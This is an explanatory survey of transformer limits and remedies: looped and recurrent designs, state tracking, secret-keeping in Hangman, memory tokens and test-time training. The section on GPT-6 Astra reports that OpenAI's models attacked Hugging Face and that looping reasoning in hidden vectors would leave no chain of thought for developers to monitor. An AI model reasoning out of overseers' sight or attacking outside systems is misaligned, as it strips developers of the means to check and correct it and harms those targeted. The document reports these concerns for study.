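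Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report that ordinary transformers also score zero in the same small-data setting, which is a more informative result. A Sudoku grid always has 81 cells, so the theorems about inputs of growing length do not rule out a plain transformer solving it. The transformers failed to learn the task from very few examples, and recurrent networks have a real advantage in that kind of learning.

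In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's puzzles, investigated where HRM's advantage came from. It found that the hierarchy of slow and fast parts contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of similar size did about as well in its place. Most of the gain came from the outer loop, in which the network repeatedly improves its last attempt, and the loop mattered most during training. Huang and colleagues later found something similar in language models, where separate slow and fast states gave mixed or worse results.

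The small networks are also hard to enlarge. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) says they matched much larger models of their time on reasoning tasks and cost far less to train. But Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad point out that TRM gets worse as it gets bigger and sometimes collapses. Their own design improved with size, which suggests the problem can be solved. Still, nobody has yet turned a network that solves Sudoku into one that can also hold a conversation.

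### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported, based on inside information, that OpenAI's new model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. TechRadar repeated the claim as fact, as did Fortune in Kahn (2026), *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on X that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". His statement, as quoted by Raschka, does not mention loops. He blamed "confused reporting" for the alarm and, according to Kahn, promised more details of the architecture later. Kahn also reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. If Kahn's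 paraphrase is accurate, they have admitted that Astra uses some looping. About a week after the release, Raschka still called the architecture a rumour without official confirmation, though he thought it highly likely to be true.

Pachocki thus described the depth of OpenAI's present models and left open how they reach it. Several designs would fit his description, including a network that runs GPT-4's number of layers twice and one that simply has up to twice as many separate layers. Either could still matter a great deal for serial tasks. On the line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their trained networks, going from 24 to 48 layers would extend the number of cup shuffles that a network can follow from about 310 to about 10,000. (They tested nothing deeper than 24 layers, so this is an extrapolation.)

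Kahn also writes that studies have found looped transformers matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. That is hard to reconcile with Schwethelm and colleagues' measurements or the modest saving for SMELT. The range would fairly describe the reduction in stored weights. For example, in a comparison between mixture-of-experts models, Huang and colleagues used 75% fewer parameters than a 112-layer model with the same amount of computation.

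Safety concerns may lead laboratories to use fewer rounds than looping allows. Developers read a model's chain of thought to check what it is doing, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that such records were one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face in July. Reasoning that stays in vectors leaves no such record. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Raschka is less worried, because a looped model can still write out its reasoning and an ordinary model also computes a great deal between tokens.

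Astra's scores are therefore poor evidence about plain transformers. If Astra loops, its results don't show what a plain transformer can do, including the 99.9% that Raschka mentions on ARC-AGI-3, a test of coping with unfamiliar environments. They also don't show that a plain transformer needed a loop, since nobody outside OpenAI can switch the loop off and measure the difference. Raschka thinks that better training methods and data account for most of Astra's success and that The Information overestimates the contribution of looping. It is also unclear how much looping contributed to Astra's long time horizon without written reasoning, which improved most on tasks with many serial steps. Some extra depth would help there, but so would training the model to use its existing layers better.

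### Does looping refute the claim or concede it?

A loop that always runs the same number of times adds nothing to what the design can compute, because we can unroll it into a fixed stack of layers, as Rumelhart and colleagues did with recurrent networks in 1986. A four-layer block that runs eight times computes the same thing as a 32-layer network whose weights repeat every four layers, apart from small additions such as a signal that marks the round. The theorems about constant depth apply to both. Sesodia and colleagues' 32-layer network could have had essentially the same weights as its successful rival, but training did not find them. Its failure is a good example of a limit on what a network learns, and it doesn't show a limit on what the design can compute.

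If the number of rounds can grow with the problem, a model does not produce each output in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for following the cups, for example, uses one set of weights for every length and needs just one more round for a list twice as long. Present models only partly fit this description. They have a maximum number of rounds, the gains from extra rounds flatten out, and Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad note that accuracy can fall when a model runs for more rounds than it did in training. Because the rounds are capped, looping alone also does not let a model follow a changing situation for an unlimited time.

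A critic might reply that the defender concedes the argument by adding a loop, because the loop supplies the missing recurrence. This is a fair point against anyone who held that a plain transformer was enough, but the defender gives up very little. A looped transformer has the same attention and feed-forward layers, reads the same tokens and still trains on all positions at once. If it counts as a transformer, premise 3 is doubtful for serial reasoning, since the change is small and works at least some of the time. If it doesn't count, the critic's conclusion applies only to a narrower class of systems, and a laboratory can build a system outside that class by reusing some layers.

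The experiments also don't show that the defender needed the loop. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the transformer with 112 separate layers beat the looped one of the same depth on all ten tests. Looping cut the number of weights by three quarters and made up most of the difference on school mathematics. Its clearest weakness was in recalling facts, which is usually fixed by adding parameters, and that doesn't require changing the architecture.

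## Keeping track of a changing situation

Extra rounds give a looped transformer more serial steps for each token, but a story or a negotiation can go on longer than any fixed number of rounds. People who follow one keep a description of the situation in mind and update it as things happen. Researchers call this state tracking, and they often call the description a belief state, meaning a compact summary of what an agent knows about its surroundings. In a game of twenty questions, the belief state is the set of possible answers that remain, and a good question shrinks it. For the shuffled cups, it is the current order of the five cups.

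Mozer and colleagues argue that the transformer's architecture is poorly suited to keeping track of a changing situation. Their position paper reports no new experiments and relies on a diagram of where information can flow, two conversations with Google's models, and other people's measurements.

### Why the state climbs the stack

Each layer of a Transformer computes its vectors from those in the layer below, at the same position and earlier ones. Suppose the network finishes computing the situation after the first event at layer 3. The situation after the second event depends on that result, so the network cannot compute it before layer 4. The situation after the third event depends on the second result, so the network cannot compute it before layer 5. If every update takes one layer, a 40-layer network can track only 38 events this way.

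The state's climb through the layers causes problems well before it reaches the top. Once the current state sits at layer 30 of a 40-layer model, the first 30 layers of every later column have to work without it. If those layers work out what "he" or "there" refers to, they use an out-of-date situation, and only the last ten layers can correct any mistake. Biran and colleagues found the same problem in models when facts became available too late in the stack.

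Mozer and colleagues grant that a network does not always run out of layers so fast. It can sometimes merge events in pairs, as with the cups, and the depth it needs then grows only logarithmically with the number of events. They cite a result by Fagnou and colleagues that tracking entities through $n$ changes of state requires $\log n + 1$ layers. The network runs out of layers quickly only if training fails to find a way to merge the updates, or if the updates cannot be merged. The problem with early layers, by contrast, can arise after a single update, and most of the evidence concerns that problem.

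### The bank and the number

One of the two conversations was with Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. The user wrote that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank, and asked whether Fred should wear boots or sandals. The model gave advice for a river bank. The user then asked if Fred was likely to find an ATM at this bank. The model answered that this was highly likely, because most banks have one, "especially those located near bodies of water popular for fishing".

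Mozer and colleagues explain this with measurements that Lepori and colleagues, including Mozer, made inside Gemma2-9B, a small open model. Lepori's team used much the same technique as Biran's, decoding a vector by copying it into another prompt. In the lower layers, the vector for "bank" mixed the two meanings, and it settled on the river only deep in the network. When the model reaches the question about the ATM, the lower layers of the new columns therefore get only the ambiguous version of "bank", which suggests money when it appears next to "ATM". The error occurs when the model forms its answer before the right meaning becomes available to the new columns.

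This is a plausible mechanism for a real mistake, but the position paper does not report how often Gemma made it. It reports that Gemini sometimes answered correctly and that newer, more powerful models are much less prone to the error, but still concludes that the example "reveals a fundamental limitation of the core architecture". As far as outsiders can tell, most of those newer models have the same one-way layers, so models with this architecture now mostly avoid the mistake. That suggests the limit is in learning and that better training has eased it.

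In the other conversation, the user asked the model to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer each guess with "higher" or "lower". Gemini 3 (Fast) answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 in its hidden reasoning and correctly answered "lower" to 60, but when the user guessed 42, it answered "lower" again.

Both failures can be explained without the topological argument. To see that "higher" is wrong for 70, a model only has to look back at its answer to 60 and compare two numbers, a task attention is well suited to. For the Thinking model, Mozer and colleagues point out that the 42 was part of the input, so a single look-up would have been enough. They add that people have known of the example since about 2020 and that developers may have trained some other models to handle it.

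### Secrets in a public transcript

It is also uncertain whether the 42 was still there to look up. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard chat interfaces discard a model's hidden reasoning after each turn. A model that has picked a secret word for Hangman then has only the public conversation to go on at the next turn, and the word isn't in it.

They prove that this cannot work. Suppose the board shows _A_E, and both "game" and "lake" still fit. The player guesses G. A host who chose "game" has to fill in the first letter, and a host who chose "lake" has to say no. If the reply depends only on the transcript, it is the same in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. (The theorem claims a little more than this. An agent that plays "game" every time meets both of its conditions, since its answers always fit one word and the transcript leaves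 others open. The proof really shows that the agent cannot vary its word from one game to the next and stay consistent.)

Baldelli and colleagues had a program play four turns of Hangman against a model, then split the conversation into copies. In one copy, they asked the model for its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a specific candidate, using five candidates that all fitted the board. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. They played 50 games for each combination of model and method. The table gives the percentage of games passed.

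| What the model can read at each turn | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the public conversation | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Also all its earlier hidden reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Also a short private note that it rewrites each turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

Four commercial-style memory systems scored between 0% and 14% because they search past conversation for relevant passages, and the secret never appeared there. The private note was usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning.

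In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. The note again helped GPT-OSS 120B, raising its score from 26% to 96%. Qwen3 32B scored only 18% with the note and 16% with its full reasoning, mostly because it tended to reveal the diagnosis. A model can therefore have the state available and still handle it badly.

The Hangman result is good evidence about chat software but almost none about transformers, because the same weights score 12% or 98% depending on what the software passes on from one turn to the next. A recurrent network would also fail if the software wiped its state after every turn and let it reread only the public conversation.

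### Looking back instead of keeping track

Transformers do well at many tasks that seem to need a running state, and Mozer and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that attention can let a transformer look information up instead of keeping track of it. In the 1990s, researchers tested recurrent networks on the "latch" problem, in which the network reads one bit at the start of a sequence and has to hold it through a long stretch of irrelevant input. Researchers invented the LSTM largely because this was difficult. It is trivial for a transformer, since the bit is still in the context window.

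The other reason is that a state usually has parts. If a story says that Anna went to the kitchen, Ben to the garden and then Anna to the cellar, the model can find Anna by looking up the last sentence about where she went. Ben's movements don't matter, and neither do Anna's earlier ones. A thousand such sentences need no more depth than three. Depth becomes a problem only when each update depends on the one before, as in "Ben took whatever Anna was holding, and Carla swapped bags with Ben". The difficulty depends on the length of the longest such chain, which can be much smaller than the number of events. Nobody seems to have measured how long these chains get in ordinary conversations.

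A defender can add that the cache is also a state, and that it can hold more than a recurrent network's fixed-size state. *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) mentions copying a long string as a task that any model with a fixed-size memory provably cannot do. But vectors in the cache don't change once they are stored, so if Fred's story goes on to say that he withdrew fifty dollars, every later column has to compute the new meaning of "bank" itself.

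People don't track situations perfectly either. Mozer and colleagues note that nobody can maintain probabilities for every way the world might be. People sample possibilities, think in typical cases, or build one concrete picture that fits what they have heard. So general intelligence cannot require exact tracking of everything. It might require the ability to keep updating one rough picture indefinitely, which a fixed stack of layers does not obviously provide.

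### Recurrence in depth and across steps

Running the same layers several times does not solve this. The looped model from the last section, which stored 28 layers and ran 112, behaves like a 112-layer stack. All positions go through each round together, so the state still has to move higher in the unrolled stack with each update that depends on the last. Since present models cap the number of rounds, looping raises the limit on how many such updates the model can make but doesn't remove it.

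Recurrence across steps instead feeds a vector from a high layer at one position into a low layer at the next. This returns the state to the bottom of the stack after every token, so it can pass through the layers again. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) compares this approach with looping in models that watch videos of a ball hidden under moving cups and similar scenes. Running the model twice, as a looped transformer, reached only 57.4% on the MET-Bench test. A version that passed the outputs of its attention layers from one group of video frames to the next scored between 91% and 100% on the four tests in the comparison.

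Mozer and colleagues sort recurrent designs by the direction of the recurrence and by how many tokens the model reads per recurrent step. Some of their examples are:

| | Many tokens per step | One token per step | Several steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence in depth | Looped transformers | Recirculation | No example found |
| Recurrence across steps | Block-recurrent transformers, which read text in chunks | State-space models, DeltaNet | DeltaProduct |
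| Both | Recurrent memory transformers, which pass memory tokens from chunk to chunk | Feedback Transformer | Coconut |

They warn that a design's inclusion in this table does not guarantee that it can track state. Looped transformers can't track state indefinitely, and neither can the most popular designs with recurrence across steps.

### What a linear update can and cannot do

Those popular designs are state-space models such as Mamba. In the simplest kind, the update is

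$$s_t = A s_{t-1} + B x_t$$

which has the same form as Prairie and colleagues' simplified loop but runs along the text and not up the stack. If the state starts at zero, then after three tokens it is

$$s_3 = A^2 B x_1 + A B x_2 + B x_3$$

In state-space models with linear updates, each token makes a separate contribution to the state. A computer can work out all the contributions at the same time and add them up, so these models train in parallel, which is a large part of their appeal. This design also limits what they can do, because attention can already add up many separate contributions in one layer. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal that state-space models with linear updates are no more expressive than ordinary transformers. On the usual conjecture, they cannot follow five cups with the state they carry from token to token.

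DeltaNet, which Schlag and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets each token choose how to change the state. Leaving aside the new information that it writes, a token multiplies the state by the matrix

$$I - \beta k k^\top$$

where $k$ is a direction of length one and $\beta$ is a number, both computed from the token. With $\beta = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\beta = 1$ the token erases whatever the state holds along $k$. The original design stopped there, so a token could only keep or shrink what was stored. Grazzi and colleagues extended the range towards $\beta = 2$, where the token reverses the content along $k$. In mathematical terms, the matrix then has a negative eigenvalue.

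Reversal is enough to swap two cups. With $k = (1, -1, 0, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta = 2$, the matrix exchanges the first two entries of the state and leaves the other three alone, which swaps the first two cups. A shuffle that moves all five cups needs up to four swaps, so DeltaProduct, a later design, applies several such matrices per token.

The order of the swaps affects the result, so the tokens no longer contribute separately. But two of these matrices multiply into a single matrix of the same size, so a computer can still merge a long list of them in pairs. A DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can therefore train in parallel and still do something that a fixed-depth transformer probably can't. Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* reports that negative eigenvalues let the DeltaNet layers in its model solve MET-Bench.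 In another 2026 project, Merrill and colleagues mixed DeltaNet layers with transformer blocks and, according to Mozer and colleagues, got a model more powerful than either kind alone.

Merging updates also has a limit. Suppose each event squares a number and adds the input, so that $s_t = s_{t-1}^2 + x_t$. Two such updates combine into a polynomial of degree 4, and 20 of them into one of degree 1,048,576. Writing down the combined rule soon takes more work than following the events one at a time. Nobody knows a parallel shortcut for updates like this, and Mozer and colleagues have them in mind when they say that indefinite tracking with an arbitrary update rule prevents parallel training. Everyday situations probably contain both updates that merge easily and updates that don't.

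### Passing deep vectors to the next token

Other designs keep ordinary attention and add a path from deep layers to shallow ones. The Feedback Transformer (Fan and colleagues) replaces the layers' separate caches with a single shared memory, computed from the output of the whole model. When the model processes the next token, its first layer can use what the last layer computed for previous tokens.

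The Recurrent Transformer makes a smaller change. In an ordinary transformer, the keys and values that layer 5 stores for a token come from the layer's input. Here they come from its output, so when layer 5 processes a token, it can build on its own results for earlier tokens. If attention concentrates on the previous position, a single layer carries out the update $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$ for as long as the text lasts. Oncescu and colleagues show that weights for this exist, but they don't claim that training finds them.

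Two designs reuse a vector the model has already computed. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, take one from a high layer at the previous token and mix it into the layers at the current token. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *T²MLR*, take it from the middle of the stack and return it to an earlier layer, because they think abstract reasoning happens mostly in the middle layers. Recirculation (Mozer and others, 2026) needs no new training. It writes a deep layer's vector back into a shallower layer of a trained model. One number sets the strength of the feedback, and another sets how much of the old vector to keep. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) proposes sending back only what the deeper layers added, instead of the whole vector.

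The clearest gains are on tasks designed to require tracking state. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) divides eight layers between a part that reads all tokens in parallel and a part that passes its state from token to token. After training on strings of at most 40 bits, two versions of the design computed the parity of 256-bit strings perfectly in all three training runs, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer did no better than chance. On the five-cups task, with sequences eight times longer than in training, the recurrent model got the final order right 97% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the transformer. On these tasks, recurrence across steps fixed the failure on longer inputs that earlier experiments had repeatedly found in transformers.

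Cai and colleagues added a look-up to the cup-shuffling task. Their prompt begins with a dictionary that assigns a random four-letter string to each of the 120 possible orders, and the model has to report the current order and its string after every shuffle. An LSTM can follow the shuffles but has to fit the dictionary into its state, while a transformer can look up the strings but loses track of the cups. Four-layer models of both kinds failed even after 400,000 training steps. A T²MLR model of the same size got nearly everything right after 150,000 steps on sequences of up to 32 shuffles, the longest it had trained on. Its accuracy fell on longer sequences, though it still got a fair share of individual tokens right.

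For ordinary text, the gains are real but small. Oncescu and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on about three billion tokens. The best ordinary transformer reached an error of 2.892 and the Recurrent Transformer reached 2.860, which means the Recurrent Transformer gave the correct next token about 3% more probability on average. It had 6 layers instead of 24, which is consistent with the idea that recurrence can replace depth. On multiple-choice tests, both kinds of model were too weak to do much better than guessing.

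Cai and colleagues report that a T²MLR model of about 136 million parameters averaged 44.1% on seven such tests, compared with 42.8% for an ordinary one. Some of this gain may be noise, because about two fifths of it comes from Winogrande, where every question has two possible answers and the models scored 52% and 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their more convincing result comes from adding the recurrent path to a finished 1.7-billion-parameter model and training it briefly on mathematics. It scored 39.9% on the school problems of GSM8K, against 35.8% for the same model with the same extra training but no recurrence. On the harder MATH500, it solved 90 problems instead of 64.

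### What sequential training costs

Recurrence across steps adds little overhead when a model generates text, because the model already produces its tokens one at a time and has the previous token's vectors in memory. The extra path adds at most about 8% to the work per token in T²MLR and 9% to the delay in the Latent Recurrent Transformer.

Feeding the last layer's output at one token into the first layer at the next would slow training. An ordinary 30-layer transformer needs only 30 sequential stages to process a passage of 2,048 tokens. With this feedback, it would need 2,048 passes in a row, or 61,440 stages. The amount of arithmetic would be the same, but most of a chip that can work on thousands of tokens at once would sit idle. Long prompts would also be slow to read. At 100 tokens per second, a model reading a 100,000-token prompt in sequence would need almost 17 minutes before it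 could begin to answer.

Designers have found several ways to speed up training. One is to approximate the recurrence with a few parallel passes. The first pass runs the whole passage without any recurrent state, and each later pass gives every token the state that the previous pass computed for the token before it. After six passes, the chain of states behind a token reaches back only five tokens, whereas in use it reaches back to the start of the conversation. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) reports that a model trained with too few passes can perform well at exactly that number but get worse as more passes bring it closer to the exact recurrence it runs when generating text.

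The amount of extra computation this method needs varies. Cai and colleagues use 16 passes through the middle layers and train the model on the last four, which makes training two to four times slower. They acknowledge that an ordinary transformer given the same training time can outperform their small model on the multiple-choice tests. Huang, He and colleagues' model first processes the whole passage, then recomputes it in two halves, the odd positions before the even ones, which takes about twice the usual computation. They compared it with an ordinary transformer given the same total computation, which was therefore trained on about twice as much text for its size. The recurrent model still predicted text better, at both 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters.

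The Recurrent Transformer avoids approximation by reordering the work. Each layer's queries depend only on its input, so the layer can compute them all in advance. As soon as the keys and values for tokens 5 and 6 are available, the software can add their contributions to the results for tokens 7 and 8, so it doesn't have to load them from memory again for each token. This reduces the memory traffic for $N$ tokens from about $N^2$ to about $N \log N$. This reordering does not work for the Feedback Transformer, because its queries depend on feedback that higher layers have not yet produced. The Recurrent Transformer's feed-forward parts still handle one position at a time, so Oncescu and colleagues had to train on 512 passages at once to keep the chip busy.

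A model can also pass its state on less often. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, a training step took about 50 times as much compute with recurrence at every token as with none, but only 2.5 times as much with recurrence at every group of frames. Mozer and colleagues suggest a similar approach for text, with one update per sentence. They also suggest training a plain transformer in parallel first and adding the recurrence near the end of training.

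None of this rules out a maintained state in a system built from attention layers. The limit is on how efficiently such a system can be trained to make arbitrary updates, and that limit is changing. Giving up some of the parallelism that made transformers practical lengthens training, so a laboratory needs a gain large enough to justify the extra time. In these experiments, the gain on ordinary text roughly offset the longer training.

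### Writing the state down

A model can already send a state from its deep layers back to the bottom of the stack by writing it out in a chain of thought. Mozer and colleagues call this a "cop out" for everyday states. They find it natural to talk oneself through a calculus problem, but "a bit weird" to keep reminding oneself how two characters in a novel are related. People make such inferences automatically and then stick to them. Having to spell them out wastes a model's computation and fills up its context window.

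The waste from writing notes is real but easy to exaggerate. A novel of 100,000 words has perhaps 6,700 sentences. If the model wrote a ten-token note after each, it would write 67,000 tokens, which takes about 11 minutes at 100 tokens per second. A person needs several hours to read the book. Most sentences change little about the situation, so far fewer notes would probably do, and in the Hangman experiments a private note of under 100 tokens was enough to keep a secret. The notes would waste electricity if hidden vectors could do the same job without them. That is a weak argument against general intelligence, since a machine need not follow a story the way people do.

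A more serious weakness of the notes is that a model may write something down and then fail to use it. Gemini's reply about footwear mentioned a river bank, so the intended meaning was available in the next turn, but the model still gave the bank an ATM. The 42 in the guessing game is a similar case, if it was still in the input. A model can also write down only what it has singled out as worth recording. People settle on a meaning for "bank" without noticing, and that meaning stays with them and shapes how they hear the next sentence. To write down every such choice, a model would have to list every ambiguous word.

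Training can deal with part of this by rewarding models for staying consistent over long conversations, and the progress on the bank example suggests that something like this has worked. Mozer and colleagues also cite studies in which models lose track of a conversation over many turns or fail to cooperate with other agents. Those failures could come from the one-way stack, from the way the software handles earlier turns, or from training on too few long conversations. Telling these apart would require training two large models on the same data, only one of them with a path from deep layers to the next token, and comparing them on long conversations. The models with such a path in the experiments above have at most about two billion parameters. Cai and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models got most of the GSM8K problems wrong both with and without the path.

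## Memory beyond the context window and learning after training

A model can keep track of a secret word through a game of Hangman by writing it in a short private note. Retaining what an engineer learns in her first year at a company is much harder, and critics give three reasons why a transformer can't do it. The context window is finite, so old text eventually drops out. Models make poor use of text that is still in the window. And the weights stop changing when training ends, so a model doesn't permanently learn from anything it reads afterwards. People often group these complaints under "memory", but they have different causes and remedies.

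The architecture is partly responsible for the finite window. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) point out in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* that with full attention, where every token can draw on all earlier ones, the computation per new token grows in proportion to the length of the text. A window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, or 83 hours of speech, and a model that stores 480,000 numbers per token would need almost a terabyte to cache it. More hardware allows a longer window, so this is a limit of computing resources. Models' poor use of the text they store seems to be mostly a limit of learning, although attention also contributes.

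Keeping an LLM's weights fixed after training is a deployment choice. Transformer describes the weights as "frozen in time," but nothing in an attention or feed-forward layer prevents them from changing. The procedure that adjusted them during training would still work after release, though whether it would do more good than harm is a separate question.

### Decay inside the window

A model's accuracy can fall long before its context window is full. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on questions about documents, with contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All 26 did worse at the longer length, with a median drop of 10.4 percentage points. Much of the loss came from models inventing answers about things the documents never mention. The rate of invented answers rose from 42% to 54% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 44% to 52% for Llama 4 Scout. Meta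 advertises a 10-million-token window for Scout, so Scout got worse with little more than 1% of that window in use.

Some newer models lose less accuracy as prompts get longer. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a test that padded a prompt of ARC-AGI puzzles with other puzzles, shown without solutions. When the prompt grew from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0%, and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant over ten runs. Because the comparison starts at 99,000 tokens, it would miss any loss that occurs below that length.

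The kind of text in the window may matter more than the amount. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports on five small open models that had to retrieve a stated fact. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 32,000 tokens of neutral text did not reduce accuracy, but filler made of statements worded like the right one lowered it to between 11% and 21%. Over 126,473 trials, the amount of attention that reached the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' error, while length explained 2% to 8%.

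The attention formula suggests why, since the weights it gives to tokens must add up to one. Suppose one sentence contains the answer and each filler token scores 15 points lower against the query. Then 32,000 filler tokens together take about 1% of the attention, while nine other sentences that score as high as the right one take 90%. The percentages from these experiments may not carry over to models with more than 3 billion parameters, the largest size tested, but larger models use the same formula or something close to it.

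Ordinary work often produces rivals like these. A long programming session, for example, fills the window with old versions of a file that resemble the current one. *FronTalk* (2026) tests models on conversations about building web pages, which easily pass 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro coped fairly well with the length, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did well in early turns and then dropped sharply. On a subset of 12 conversations, Claude's results could improve when the researchers shrank its window, even to 10,000 tokens. Discarding text can therefore help a model that has trouble telling current information from outdated information.

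### Passing memory tokens between segments

A model can get past its window by reading a long text in segments and carrying some vectors from each segment to the next. *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022) does this with memory tokens, which are extra positions in the input that correspond to no word. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), Burtsev and colleagues had introduced such tokens in 2020 as a shared scratchpad within a single window. If $X_t$ is segment number $t$ and $M_t$ stands for the vectors that come out of the last layer at the memory positions, then

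$$(M_t, Y_t) = T(M_{t-1}, X_t)$$

where $T$ is the whole transformer and $Y_t$ is its ordinary output for the segment. The next segment starts with $M_t$ in its input. During training, the error signal travels back through the memory tokens into earlier segments, so the model can learn what to store for later.

This is recurrence with one step per segment, so the memory can cross any number of segments. An earlier design, Transformer-XL, let each layer read the vectors cached from the layer below in the previous segment. Information then moves up one layer for every segment it crosses, so the number of layers limits how many segments it can cross.

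The survey *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) reports that memory tokens extended a BERT model, a small transformer for analysing text, to two million tokens, with high accuracy at retrieving stored information. A memory of 16 vectors of 768 numbers each holds 12,288 numbers, or about one for every 160 tokens. A model with so little memory has to discard nearly everything and keep what its training task is likely to require. *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (2024) eases this limit by storing every past memory state and letting the model search through them. The stored memory then grows with the text, though much more slowly than a full cache would.

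A more recent design, *Maglev* (2026), drops the separate memory tokens and updates a fixed-size memory at every token. With about 435 million parameters, it averaged 56.4% accuracy on a set of standard tests, compared with 54.1% for a similar transformer that sees only a sliding window of recent tokens. The gain shows that the memory holds useful information, but a model with full attention would have been a stronger baseline.

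### Learning while reading

Tandon and colleagues store the past in the weights themselves. Imagine a transformer without any attention, so that it predicts each word from the one before. A novel mentions a Captain Orlov on its first page, and the model, having never met him, predicts some other name after "Captain". In test-time training, the model measures its error and adjusts its weights a little to make "Orlov" likelier in that place. The first page has now left a trace, and the model can use it when the captain returns. The update after token $t$ is

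$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

where $W_t$ are the weights, $\ell_t$ is the error in predicting that token, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. This is what happens in ordinary training, except that here the model does it while somebody is using it.

Starting from ordinary weights, the updates helped only slightly in a small experiment. Tandon and colleagues therefore chose the initial weights $W_0$ to minimise

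$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

which is the average error when the model updates its weights as it reads a text of $T$ tokens. In other words, training looks for weights that learn well from a few steps, and need not be the best weights to use unchanged. In the small experiment, this brought a model without attention almost level with one that had full attention.

The full system puts attention back but limits it to the most recent 8,000 tokens. It takes one update step per 1,000 tokens and changes only feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the blocks. A second feed-forward layer in each of those blocks stays fixed to protect what the model learned in training. With 3 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, the system predicted the next token slightly better than a transformer with full attention. It kept this lead as texts grew longer, while two recurrent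 designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind. Because the work per token stayed constant, the system also ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention at 128,000 tokens.

The same system was very bad at finding a pass-key hidden in a long text. Scores are percentages.

| Length of text (tokens) | Share of the text inside the attention window | Sliding window only | With test-time training | Full attention |
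|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16,000 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 100 |
| 32,000 | 25 | 26 | 24 | 100 |
| 64,000 | 12.5 | 13 | 13 | 100 |
| 128,000 | 6.25 | 7 | 6 | 99 |

The scores follow the share of the text that is still within the attention window. If the pass-key was equally likely to be anywhere in the text, the model found it when it was among the last 8,000 tokens and hardly ever otherwise. The updates improved the model's predictions but apparently preserved none of the exact details. Tandon and colleagues accept this trade-off, comparing the model to someone who has forgotten the first word of her first machine learning lecture but still benefits from what the lecture taught her.

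Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, get better recall from a separate memory network that learns to link keys with values. Its weights $\mathcal{M}_t$ change according to

$$\mathcal{M}_t = \mathcal{M}_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t)$$

The gradient is large when a token $x_t$ differs from what came before, so surprising tokens change the memory most. The term $S_{t-1}$ carries some of this surprise over to later tokens, which helps the memory store what follows a surprising event, such as the sentences after an explosion in a story. The full version also gradually erases old contents. One variant found a hidden number in 97% of texts of 16,000 tokens, compared with 4% for an earlier design with gradient updates and 0% for Mamba 2.

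The Google team also claims that Titans works beyond two million tokens. The evidence comes from BABILong, which tests whether a model can combine facts scattered through extremely long documents. A small Titans model beat GPT-4 on it, but the researchers had trained only Titans on the task.

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the design from its description because no official code was available. They worked at a small scale, with sequences of 128 to 512 tokens. Adding the memory consistently improved on attention alone, but the whole system did not always beat standard models. They then froze the rest of the network and let only the memory learn from a collection of news articles. After 50 passes through the articles, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place. Results at this scale are weak evidence about sequences of two million tokens,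 but they suggest that a memory useful within one text may not accumulate knowledge across many.

### Learning that lasts

Test-time training doesn't solve the problem of frozen weights if the model returns to $W_0$ for the next text. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) write in *Nested Learning* that what a model learns this way "does not persist once the current context is removed". They compare deployed language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. A deployed model likewise has only what it learned in training and what is in its context window.

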